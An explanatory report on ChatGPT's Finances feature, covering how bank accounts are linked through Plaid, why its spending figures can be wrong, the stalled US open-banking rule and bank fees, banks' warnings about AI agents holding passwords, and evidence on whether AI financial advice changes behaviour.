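# ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its access to users' bank accounts

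## What the feature does and who can use it

Finances is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that lets users link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. ChatGPT reads the data, shows it on a dashboard and answers users' questions about their money. OpenAI released the feature on May 15, 2026 as a preview for US subscribers to Pro, its most expensive consumer plan, and began extending it to free ChatGPT accounts on October 2. Supporters see it as the kind of guidance that only wealthier people could buy before. Critics object to an AI company holding bank data, or to a chatbot giving financial advice without any legal duty to the person it advises.

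### Connecting accounts

Setup usually takes a few minutes. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, the user opens Finances, selects "Get started" and signs in to each bank or broker through Plaid. Typing "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation starts the same process. Plaid, a US company that American Banker calls a data aggregator in *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, collects customers' account data from many financial institutions and passes it to apps with their permission. The business news site Quartz reported that the connection covered more than 12,000 institutions at launch, including Chase, Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, American Express and Capital One.

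Some institutions share only part of a user's data. A bank may share balances but not the full transaction history, and a lender may leave out the interest rate or due date. ChatGPT can use only the data it receives, so two people with similar accounts at different banks may see rather different dashboards. The data refreshes automatically, and the Finances page shows the time of the last sync. If a bank's connection fails, the page may keep showing older figures until the connection recovers.

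A user can connect credit data, bank accounts, or both. For credit data, Experian, one of the three large US credit bureaus (companies that keep records of what people borrow and repay), checks the user's identity on its own form and then sends the credit report and score to OpenAI. The score is VantageScore 3.0, which runs from 300 to 850. Many lenders use other scoring models, so a mortgage lender may see a different number. Checking the score in ChatGPT does not lower it.

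Experian updates the credit report once a month, so the report can still show a card balance that the user paid off last week, even though the linked bank account already shows the payment.

### The dashboard, questions and financial memories

Quartz listed four parts to the dashboard at launch: portfolio performance, spending, subscriptions and upcoming payments. It now has nine widgets. Two cover spending, one by category and one comparing the month so far with recent trends. The rest cover upcoming payments, subscriptions, household bills, net worth over time, how a portfolio is divided among shares, bonds, funds, cash and crypto, the day's movement in each shareholding, and the credit score. A widget appears only if ChatGPT has enough data to fill it.

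Users can ask questions on the Finances page or in an ordinary chat, where ChatGPT can use the connected data when it is relevant. It may also cite the data behind an answer. Some of OpenAI's sample questions are lookups, such as which subscriptions the user pays for or whether a payment was made twice. Others require judgment, such as how much cash to keep in a checking account or how to pay down credit card debt. On taxes, ChatGPT can organize information and point to possible deductions.

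OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), compares ChatGPT's answers with and without account data to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without the data, ChatGPT gave the usual tips to order less takeout, cut subscriptions and wait 48 hours before larger purchases. With the data, it based its plan on a $110,000 salary and on spending between February 1 and May 9, which included about $1,620 on dining, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transportation. It proposed a monthly cap for each of these categories, a weekly grocery target and canceling some subscriptions, and estimated that these changes could save about $705 a month in total. It also advised an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings.

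The second answer is far more specific, but its numbers are inconsistent. Spending $1,620 on dining over those 98 days comes to about $500 a month, so the proposed $450 cap would free about $50 a month, not the $200 listed in the plan. The same calculation for the other categories puts the plan's total savings between $230 and $370 a month. A user who kept to every cap would still not free enough money for the $500 transfer. OpenAI chose this example for its own announcement, and the mistake is hard to spot because the figures look so exact.

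Errors can also arise before ChatGPT does any reasoning. Suppose a user buys $80 of groceries on a credit card and later pays the card bill from a checking account. If the software treats both entries as spending, it counts $160 instead of $80. OpenAI warns of this problem with card payments, and of similar ones with transfers, reimbursements and pending transactions that appear twice. The user can ask which transactions went into a total, reclassify any that are wrong and have ChatGPT remember the correction.

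ChatGPT can save such corrections as "financial memories", OpenAI's term for facts about a user's money and goals that ChatGPT keeps from conversations and uses in later ones. OpenAI suggests telling ChatGPT things that account data does not show, such as that the user owes their parents money, splits the rent with a partner or hopes to buy a car early next year. Memories also cover assets and debts that Plaid cannot reach, such as a house or a private loan. Users can view and delete memories from the Finances page. Memories are not part of the account data, so a user who disconnects Experian, for instance, has to delete the related memories and past conversations separately.

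### What ChatGPT can see and what it cannot do

Once a user has connected accounts through Plaid, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, meaning what the user owes. It cannot see full account numbers. The connection gives read-only access, which is permission to see account data without being able to move money or change anything. ChatGPT therefore cannot use Finances to:

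- transfer money or pay bills
- buy or sell investments
- change account settings or retirement contributions
- open or close accounts
- file taxes
- dispute an entry on a credit report or freeze the user's credit

The limits apply to Finances, but other parts of ChatGPT can do more. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August 25 to let ChatGPT work on some websites that require a login, and it asks for confirmation before completing a payment. On November 13 OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, described in *Note de lansare*, the Romanian edition of its product changelog. Wallet lets a "dot", an AI agent that keeps working between conversations, pay with the user's saved card after the user reviews the merchant, items and total and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet is separate from Finances and is gradually becoming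 available to US Pro subscribers. The statement that ChatGPT cannot spend users' money therefore needs more qualification in December than it did in May.

OpenAI has said from the start that it wants the feature to do more than answer questions. In the launch announcement, it promised a link with Intuit, the maker of tax and accounting software, through which users might apply for a credit card or book a tax expert inside ChatGPT.

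OpenAI also says ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer, or law firm". A fiduciary is legally bound to act in a client's best interest, even when other advice would earn the fiduciary more. A registered investment adviser is a person or firm registered with US federal or state authorities to give paid investment advice, and is also a fiduciary. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or on its own account. OpenAI holds users responsible for what they decide and tells them to consult a qualified professional before making decisions with legal, tax or investment consequences.

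According to the same help page, ChatGPT can help users weigh debt against an emergency fund or decide whether to put more into a retirement account, which are questions people pay advisers to discuss. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*, argued at launch that the risk lies in this gap between what the product looks like and what it legally is.

### Where it came from

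OpenAI justified the launch by pointing to existing demand. It said more than 200 million people a month already came to ChatGPT for budgeting, questions about investments, planning for future goals "and more". This is the company's own count, and the category is loosely defined. The Next Web's article at one point describes the figure as 200 million monthly conversations, but OpenAI was counting people. The figure is a poor guide to how many people might use Finances, because the feature works only in the US and the announcement did not break the number down by country. Asking a chatbot how to budget is also a much smaller step than giving it access to bank account data.

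In April 2026, a month before the launch, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, an AI personal finance start-up. Ethan Bloch had co-founded Hiro in 2024, and the Miami Herald reported that it had helped clients plan and manage more than $1 billion in assets. Bloch was already known for Digit, a savings app that the lender Oportun bought in 2021 for more than $200 million.

OpenAI described the Hiro deal as an "acqui-hire", a purchase made to hire the staff, and about ten Hiro employees joined OpenAI. Hiro shut its app on April 20 and had deleted its users' data by May 13. The deal was OpenAI's second of this kind in about half a year, after its purchase of the investment app Roi.

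It is unclear how much of Finances the Hiro team built. OpenAI said the team's expertise had helped but did not credit it with the whole product. Quartz, citing the technology site Engadget, reported that work had begun before the acquisition. The dates make that seem likely, since a month is very little time to build and test a service that reads bank accounts.

### The rollout

Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, told Bloomberg at the launch that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with", and the feature has changed a good deal since. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's announcement and release notes. The last comes from *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026), a report published on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) about an OpenAI post on X.

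| Date in 2026 | What changed | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Preview opens in the US, on the web and iOS | Pro |
| June 25 | Second plan and Android app added | Plus and Pro |
| September 21 | Experian credit report and score added | Plus and Pro |
| October 2 | Rollout to the two cheapest plans begins | Free and Go join Plus and Pro |
| November 12 | Finances added to the Mac desktop app | Not specified |

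OpenAI's update on the Plus release is dated June 25, but some accounts put the release at the end of June. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, reported it on June 30.

Reports of the original price also differ. Quartz and 9to5Mac reported that Pro cost $100 a month, while The Next Web reported $200. OpenAI's release notes list Pro tiers at both prices, plus a $500 tier since September 29. The cheapest plan with the feature therefore cost $100 a month in May and $20, the price of Plus, from late June, and the feature has been available for free since October.

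Free users may not get quite the same feature as subscribers. At launch, conversations with connected accounts ran by default on GPT-5.5 Thinking, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's notes, ordinary chats have since early October used GPT-6 Sol for Plus and Pro users and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. Finances probably follows the same division, in which case free users' questions go to a different model from those of Plus and Pro subscribers. Credit scores were initially an extra for paying users, but the current help page lists them without distinguishing between plans.

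Other additions are harder to date. On September 23 OpenAI let users use their connected apps in spoken conversations, but its note did not mention Finances by name. By November 新浪网 was listing voice among the feature's functions, along with stock watchlists, savings goals, a weekly update on the user's finances and custom financial tools.

OpenAI still limits Finances to the United States. It is easily confused with a UK app that Experian released inside ChatGPT in August 2026. That app displays a user's credit score and its history and compares offers on current accounts, as Greenberg reported in *UK Users Can Now Access Their Credit Scores on ChatGPT*. Experian built it so that the AI model neither receives the score nor uses it in answers. The score appears in Experian's own logged-in window, according to BIIA's *Experian brings personalised credit scores to ChatGPT in a UK first*, and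 anyone who wants the full report has to go to Experian's app or website. With Finances, OpenAI receives the credit data, and a user can ask ChatGPT which card hurts their score most.

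## How bank data reaches ChatGPT, and whether banks must allow it

Finances depends on Plaid's access to banks, and no regulator can currently enforce a federal duty on banks to cooperate. A 2024 rule would have required banks to share the data for free, but a court has blocked its enforcement while the government rewrites it. At least one large bank has sought fees for access.

### Linking an account

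After choosing "Connect with Plaid" in Finances, the user picks a bank in Plaid's window. The next step depends on the bank.

Many banks run an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software can request data. Plaid typically sends a customer of such a bank to the bank's website or app, where the customer enters a password, passes any security check and chooses which accounts to share. Plaid then receives a token, a long string of characters that it sends with later requests instead of the password. The token allows only the access the customer agreed to, and the customer can cancel it without changing the password.

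At other banks, the customer types their username and password into Plaid's window, and Plaid's software uses them to log in and copy the account information, a method called screen scraping. *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that screen scraping may add security and privacy risks. It also finds that APIs are most common at larger banks, because building and running one costs a small bank relatively more.

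OpenAI's help page does not list which method each bank uses, but its troubleshooting advice suggests that some users still give Plaid their bank password. According to the page, Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even when the bank does not, a problem that could not arise if users signed in on the bank's own site.

Either way, OpenAI requests the balances, transactions, investments and liabilities from Plaid and does not need the password. ChatGPT also sorts the transactions into categories during the first sync, which occasionally takes several hours. OpenAI's help page gives no schedule for later syncs and no standard length of history, both of which affect the accuracy of the answers.

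A working connection can also stop because the bank may require a new security code, a password reset or agreement to updated terms, or the customer may have to turn on data sharing in the bank's settings. Some banks don't appear in Plaid's list because Plaid may not support them, may not get the types of data Finances needs, or may be having trouble connecting.

The ban on moving money is partly technical, because the connection is read-only. If the model misread a request and tried to pay a bill through Finances, it could not. This limit comes from the access OpenAI has asked for. Plaid also links bank accounts to payment apps such as Venmo, so OpenAI could ask users for wider access in a future version.

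Other limits depend on OpenAI's own software and policies. For example, ChatGPT does not use connected accounts in temporary chats, and OpenAI promises to delete synced data within 30 days of disconnection. The bank cannot enforce either limit through its token, because the data is already on OpenAI's systems.

### Why the figures can be wrong

A bank account records money moving in and out, but not which of those movements were spending. Software has to work that out, and it can easily misclassify card payments.

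Take a user who brings home $4,000 in a month, pays $1,500 in rent from a checking account and buys $1,000 of goods on a credit card. At the end of the month the user pays off the card from checking. The accounts then contain these entries:

| Entry | Account | Amount | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Checking | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Purchases | Credit card | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment of card bill | Checking | $1,000 | $0 |
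| **Total** | | **$3,500** | **$2,500** |

The user spent $2,500 and has $1,500 left. Software that counts the card payment as spending reports $3,500 spent and $500 left. If the user asks for an emergency fund that covers three months of spending, ChatGPT would suggest $10,500 based on that total, instead of $7,500. It might also propose cuts that the user does not need to make.

The obvious fix is to match the $1,000 that left checking with the $1,000 that reached the card, and count neither as spending. That works only if the user has linked both accounts. If the card isn't linked, the payment from checking is the only record of the purchases, and leaving it out would make spending look $1,000 too low. ChatGPT therefore needs information about which accounts are not linked, and often only the user can provide it.

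Transfers cause the same trouble. A user who moves $500 into a savings account at another bank has not spent anything, but if the savings account is not linked, the money seems to leave. Reimbursements also distort the figures. Someone who pays $240 for a group dinner and gets $180 back from friends has spent $60, but the accounts show a $240 restaurant bill and, separately, $180 coming in, which software may count as income.

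Pending transactions are a smaller problem. When a customer uses a card, the bank lists the charge as pending, then replaces it with a final entry when the payment settles. The amount may change in between. For example, a $50 restaurant charge can become $60 once the tip is added. If the software does not match the two entries, it counts $110 in spending. This error often disappears when the bank removes the pending entry, whereas a double-counted card bill can recur every month.

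Missing history is harder to notice because nothing on the dashboard looks wrong. OpenAI's launch example used spending from February 1 to May 9. If that customer paid a $1,200 insurance premium every January, the payment would not appear, and a budget based on those 14 weeks would overstate the money available by $100 a month. Some banks provide only a limited history, so the next sync may not add the missing months.

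Balances go out of date too. Suppose a checking account held $900 at the last sync and a $700 loan payment has gone out since. A user who asks whether they can afford a $400 purchase could get a yes and then overdraw the account. The bank's own app is the safer place to look when a decision depends on today's balance.

Any budgeting app that works from the same data has to deal with these errors, whether or not it uses AI. An advantage of ChatGPT is that users can correct it in ordinary language. But they have to suspect a mistake first, and a written savings plan shows less of the underlying arithmetic than a list of transactions does.

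### The federal rule on sharing bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic data about their own accounts. Congress left the details to a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which finished its rule in October 2024.

Customers already had a right to see their data, and the Section 1033 rule would have required banks to also send it to a company the customer chose. The rule would have applied to banks and credit unions with at least $850 million in assets and to certain other financial firms. They would have had to provide 24 months of transactions, account terms and other details without charging the customer or the company. The largest institutions had until April 2026 to comply, and the smallest ones covered had until April 2030.

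Companies receiving the data also had to limit their collection and use to what was "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer had requested, which might have restricted an AI company's other uses of the data. According to *CFPB Pushes Move to an Open Banking System*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, access would have lapsed after a year unless the customer renewed it. Customers could also have withdrawn permission at any time and had their data deleted. Banks had to build dedicated interfaces for data requests, part of an effort to move the industry away from screen scraping.

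Even in full force, the rule would not have covered everything that Finances displays. The American Banker article *The CFPB plans to kill the 1033 rule. Open banking lives on* lists the covered products as checking accounts, prepaid cards, credit cards and digital wallets. Mortgages and ordinary investment holdings are not on that list, so the net worth and portfolio widgets would still have depended largely on financial institutions sharing data voluntarily.

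Finances can operate lawfully without the rule. US privacy law already lets customers direct a bank to share their data, and the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that at least 100 million consumers had authorized such access by 2024. The rule would have barred banks from refusing these requests or setting a price that amounted to a refusal.

Forcht Bank, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the CFPB on the day it finished the rule. After the change of administration, the CFPB told the court in May 2025 that it too considered the rule unlawful. Two months later it said it would rewrite the rule instead. That August it formally reopened the rule in a notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), and asked for comments on fees, security, privacy and who may request data on a customer's behalf.

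On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves of the federal district court in eastern Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes rewriting it. He found that the banks would probably win their case. He read Section 1033 as giving access to consumers and to agents with fiduciary-like duties, but not to commercial third parties, according to PYMNTS in *Court Halts CFPB's Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*.

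That reading could matter a great deal to OpenAI, which says it is not a fiduciary. If the new rule adopts that reading, a customer could still ask a bank to send data to ChatGPT, and the bank could agree, but OpenAI would probably have no legal right to demand the data. Scott Pearson, a lawyer at Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, similarly told American Banker that the law entitles consumers to their information, which is different from entitling third parties to all of it.

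Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, argued for a broader reading of the law in a November 2025 letter to the CFPB, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They noted that the law's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". They said the 2024 rule's own conditions protected customers well enough, and that a fiduciary requirement would mainly shut out financial technology firms (fintechs) and benefit big banks.

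The senators have a good practical point, since few people could do much with years of raw bank records unless a company processed them. But the judge's reading also has some basis, because agents and trustees ordinarily owe duties to the people they act for. His order was preliminary, so the question remains open.

The rewrite has been slow. In January, Bloomberg Law reported in *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) that the CFPB had dropped a plan to issue changes quickly through an interim rule and would go through full public comment. On March 30 an appeals court paused the appeals against Reeves's order to wait for the rewrite. Two days later the original compliance deadline for the largest banks passed without effect, and the law firm Cozen O'Connor wrote in *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) that the rule existed only on paper.

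The CFPB sent its new proposal to the White House for review on August 6, 2026. The review was still under way as of October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services to banks. The usual 90-day limit for such reviews fell in early November, but the White House can extend it. Once the proposal is published, the public would have around 60 days to comment, and the CFPB would then have to write a final version. An enforceable new rule is therefore unlikely until well into 2027.

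The text of the CFPB's new open banking proposal was not public when the agency submitted it for review. In *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expected the basic duties to build interfaces and protect the data to survive in some form. In *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, PYMNTS cited a law firm's June report that the CFPB was considering a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. Experts quoted in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) said either side may sue over the details.

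New York may act on its own. Two matching bills introduced there in March 2026 would ban fees for sharing data with companies the customer has authorized, extend the right to small businesses and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would apply to out-of-state banks with New York customers. Both were still in committee in October.

### JPMorgan's fees

The argument over fees became urgent in July 2025, when JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told data aggregators that it would start charging them. The senators' letter quotes a Forbes estimate that Plaid's bill would be $300 million a year, more than 75% of its 2024 revenue. Plaid connects to thousands of institutions, and similar charges from a few other large banks would have pushed its total bill above its revenue.

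The two companies settled in September 2025. Their agreement includes a pricing structure, but they did not publish the terms. They said it would not affect Plaid's existing customer contracts or prices. The $300 million was therefore an opening demand, and the public cannot tell how much of it is in the final agreement. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, which launched Finances eight months later, bears any of the cost.

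JPMorgan complained that many of the data requests it received from apps relied on permission customers had given once, when they signed up, and were not prompted by customers looking at their accounts at that moment. The Bank Policy Institute likewise suggested that a budgeting app should fetch new transactions only "occasionally". The senators cited that suggestion as evidence that banks want to hold back competing products.

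Finances syncs automatically, so it depends on this kind of background request. If banks charged for each request, or for each one above a free allowance, Plaid or OpenAI would have to absorb the cost, pass it on or refresh the data less often. Fewer refreshes would mean more out-of-date balances. The cost could also matter more now that free ChatGPT users can link their accounts.

Banks justify the fees by pointing to the cost of running the interfaces. The Bank Policy Institute listed infrastructure, staff and cybersecurity among the costs, and bank groups add that companies in other industries commonly charge for API access. Fintech trade groups reply that banks already pay for these things as part of running a modern bank. The senators also argued that only JPMorgan can supply the records of a JPMorgan account, so an app cannot look for a cheaper source, and that a bank with its own competing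 financial products has a reason to set the price too high.

The banks' cost argument supports charging something, since the CFPB acknowledged that interfaces cost money to build and run, but it doesn't show that $300 million a year was a fair price. A fee tied to documented costs would address much of the concern about competition. It would still breach the 2024 rule, though, and the senators maintain that the law requires free access.

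The banks also complained in their lawsuit that they would be liable for breaches but unable to recover their costs, PYMNTS reported in *With CFPB Closed, Open Banking Awaits Next Steps*. The 2024 rule did not create a new way to divide losses between banks and apps, so existing consumer protection rules would still have determined who pays after fraud. Under those rules, a customer who finds an unauthorized payment normally turns to the bank first, even if the thief got the account details elsewhere.

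This worry seems better founded than the argument over server costs, because a bank cannot supervise the security of every company its customers choose. But fees are a poor remedy, because a payment from Plaid to JPMorgan does not settle who would compensate a customer after a breach. Contracts can settle that, and those that banks and aggregators now negotiate cover liability, security standards and audit rights as well as price.

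Positions do not split strictly by party. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats urge CFPB to ignore big banks' interest* reported that two leading House Republicans, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, had praised the CFPB's work on the issue but also wanted consumers to remain able to share data with authorized firms. The Consumer Bankers Association supported the rewrite, saying the 2024 rule had brought uncertainty and possible security risks to a system that already worked. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, urged the agency to keep the rule's main elements.

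### Banks' warnings about AI agents and passwords

In October 2026 banks also objected to AI agents that log in to customers' accounts. *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News, 2026) reported that banks had detected such agents. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that major banks were restricting them.

Bank of America then emailed customers, urging them never to give their username and password to another person or an outside service, including an AI tool (Slashdot, *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password*, 2026, relaying a TechCrunch report). In *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, Keverenge (2026) added that customers who voluntarily give an agent access to an account could be responsible for what it does there, subject to consumer protection law.

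An agent with a customer's password may be able to do anything the customer can do on the bank's website, including sending money and changing contact details. The bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, and the customer may have to change the password to end the agent's access. When Plaid connects through a bank's API, the bank knows that Plaid is making the request, and the customer can end the access without changing the password. Finances also has no permission to make payments, so a mistaken answer cannot by itself move money out of an account.

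The difference also matters for losses. US rules limit what customers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means to do so and hadn't told the bank to stop it. It is less clear how this applies to a software agent, and Bank of America warns customers that they may have to bear the loss.

Bank of America's advice that customers not give their passwords to outside services is sensible, even though banks have commercial reasons to keep AI companies at a distance, as the dispute over fees suggests. The advice is not an objection to Finances when the user signs in on the bank's own site, but it does apply where Plaid still relies on screen scraping, because the user then gives Plaid the password. Plaid may use the password only to read the account, but it could allow much more.

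ChatGPT users can also run into the problem outside Finances if they let ChatGPT work on websites that require a login. Someone who links a bank through Plaid and later lets ChatGPT act on a bank's website has given it two very different kinds of access, even though they typed both requests into the same chat box.

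## The view that it gives ordinary people guidance only the wealthy could buy

Supporters of Finances say that most people manage their money without expert help, and that a chatbot with access to their accounts can offer some of that help for little or nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. Most people have no financial adviser, because advisers cost too much or look for clients with more money.
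2. Many of them already ask ChatGPT about money.
3. ChatGPT gives better answers when it has data from the user's own accounts.
4. People who get better answers make better decisions, such as saving more or paying off debt sooner.

OpenAI and Plaid, the two companies behind the feature, made most of this case at launch, and both benefit when people link their accounts. OpenAI wrote that people often have to piece together accounts, apps, loans and spreadsheets to see where they stand, and may still not know what to do next. It said it aimed to make the feature available to everyone. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), wrote that consumers want services that understand their situation and "prompt them to act".

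OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as a replacement for professional advice, so the argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice.

### The cost and reach of human advice

About a quarter to a third of US adults use a financial adviser. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a 2026 Gallup study in which three-quarters of adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 32% had used a professional adviser, or about 24% of all adults. Northwestern Mutual's *Only half of American millionaires plan to leave an inheritance* (2025) reports that 34% of the general population and 74% of millionaires work with an adviser. Northwestern Mutual and Edward Jones, Gallup's partner in its study, both sell financial advice.

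"Only the wealthy" is therefore an exaggeration, but the gap in who uses advisers is wide. Gallup also grouped people by whether their finances support the life they want, which is not quite the same as grouping them by income. Among those who had sought guidance, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" had used an adviser, compared with 14% of the "financially stressed".

Price explains part of the gap. Envestnet's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% Since 2023* (2026) reports a survey of 491 US advisers, whose average annual retainer had risen from $4,484 in 2023 to $6,815. A companion article, Envestnet's *RIA financial planning fees vs. financial advisors*, gives separate averages for registered investment advisers and for others:

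| Type of fee | Registered investment advisers | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $3,023 | $2,771 |
| Annual retainer | $7,550 | $5,237 |
| Monthly subscription | $990 | $190 |
| Hourly rate | $310 | $261 |
| Yearly share of the assets managed | 0.94% | 1.01% |

About six in ten of these advisers charge a share of the client's assets, which also gives them a reason to prefer richer clients. At 1%, a client with $500,000 to invest brings in $5,000 a year and a client with $10,000 brings in $100. Someone with credit card debt and no investments brings in nothing. ThinkAdvisor (2026), citing research by Cerulli Associates, reported that even households with $100,000 to $2 million in financial assets tend to be "less advised".

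Cheaper options exist. About 40% of the advisers in TrueAdvisor's data, drawn from its own directory, accept clients with less than $25,000. Two hours with a registered investment adviser would cost about $620, although only 12% of those in the Envestnet survey charge by the hour. Vanguard, Betterment and Wealthfront charge around 0.25% to 0.3% a year to manage a portfolio, according to Money's *How Much Should You Pay a Financial Advisor?*, but that service does little for someone whose main problem is debt.

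TIAA's *The value of financial advice* (2026) argues that misconceptions keep people from using advisers more than real barriers do, because people assume their finances are too simple or their savings too small. But TIAA sells financial advice, and the assumption is reasonable for many people. A household with $5,000 in savings would spend more than half of it on a typical flat-fee plan.

This argument is stronger now that Finances has a free version in the US. At the May price, a year of the feature cost as much as several hours with a human adviser.

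Free help can still go unused. In an April 2025 Gallup survey, only 12% of US adults said they relied on government consumer resources for financial information to any degree, and 14% used advice programs from an employer. Supporters can fairly answer that people already open ChatGPT for other reasons.

### How many people ask AI about money

Estimates of how many Americans ask AI about money range from about one in seven to half. In Gallup's 2026 study, 18% of those who had sought financial guidance had used AI tools, or roughly 14% of all adults. A survey published by Credit One Bank (2026) found that 26% had done so in the past year. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a TD Bank survey in which 77% of Gen Z and 30% of baby boomers used AI to make financial decisions. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys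 in which around half of US and UK adults reported using AI for financial guidance.

Differences in wording probably account for some of this. "Using AI to make financial decisions" could include asking what a term on a loan form means. Gallup's figure looks the most reliable for the US because Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling (The Commercial Record, 2026). Even 14% of US adults is more than 30 million people.

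Gallup's breakdown by financial wellbeing supports this view better than its headline numbers do. Among financially stressed people who sought guidance, more had used AI (21%) than a professional adviser (14%), though twice as many had turned to family (43%) as to AI. Among financially fulfilled people who sought guidance, 15% had used AI and 60% an adviser.

About three in ten US adults have at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, compared with 79% for financial advisers. Only 3% have a great deal of confidence in AI. Low trust does not necessarily stop people from acting on AI's advice. In Credit One Bank's survey, 20% said they had made a significant financial decision mainly on an AI tool's recommendation.

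### The benefit of using real accounts

ChatGPT would presumably give better guidance if it could see a user's accounts, and some indirect evidence supports this. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending and investing. The researchers then adjusted those questions to fit simulated people, sent them to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life.

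They also tried a more structured prompt that detailed the person's finances. The resulting advice relied less on rules of thumb and kept spending steadier after events such as a job loss. But the prompt also asked for life-cycle planning and told the model to act in the user's best interest, so the financial detail may explain only part of the improvement.

The wording of ordinary users' questions also mattered, with questions from people with high financial literacy leading to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than questions from people with low literacy. Linked accounts might narrow that gap because users would no longer have to remember to mention an expensive card balance, but they would not help users who never ask about debt.

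Some users say the feature has helped them. OpenAI's announcement quotes Richard Sohn, a psychologist who tested it and said it helped him work out "a realistic monthly plan I could actually follow" for paying off his mortgage. Schwartz (2026) wrote in TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature* that it "opened a new window into how I spend my money". These are testimonials, and OpenAI chose the first one. Sohn also tested it on the Pro plan and owns a home, so he is hardly typical of the ordinary people the feature is said to help.

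Citing Plaid's survey figures on AI tools in general, Robinson reported that 64% of consumers who had used AI for their finances said it made them better at evaluating financial products, and 53% said it helped them manage daily spending. People may feel better informed without saving more money.

### Whether guidance changes what people do

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people will follow the advice. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that "we know very little" about the advice people get from AI and whether they act on it. In his team's simulation, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's recommendations had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But the simulated people followed the advice every year, which real people may not do.

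In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choice.

Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved toward the recommendation, making about half the suggested adjustment on average. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 80% of the money in risky funds and the other 40%, the two groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart instead of 40. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

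So people do respond to AI advice, at least when they can act on it immediately, but it is less clear that they benefited. The two recommendations led people to take different amounts of risk but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Participants whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommended one revised more but did not end up significantly closer to it. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that the investors who could benefit most from guidance are often the least likely to get or follow it.

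A November experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) was less encouraging. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money. A donation is largely a question of values, though, and advice may have more effect on someone who is unknowingly paying 25% interest on a credit card while keeping cash in a savings account.

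Neither experiment followed people's own finances over months. Research on financial education comes closer, although a course differs from a chatbot. A much-cited 2014 review by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer concluded that financial education programs explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behavior, according to a 2021 presentation by Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*.

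A later review by the same team, *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022), was more positive. It combined 76 randomized experiments covering more than 160,000 people and found that education improved behavior on average. *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*, a summary from the financial literacy research center GFLEC, reports that the results were strongest for budgeting, saving and credit, which are also the main uses of Finances.

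The effects are still small. In an early version of the analysis, Kaiser (2019) used the 2014 review's method on both sets of experiments and got an average effect on behavior of 0.049 standard deviations, up from 0.018. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

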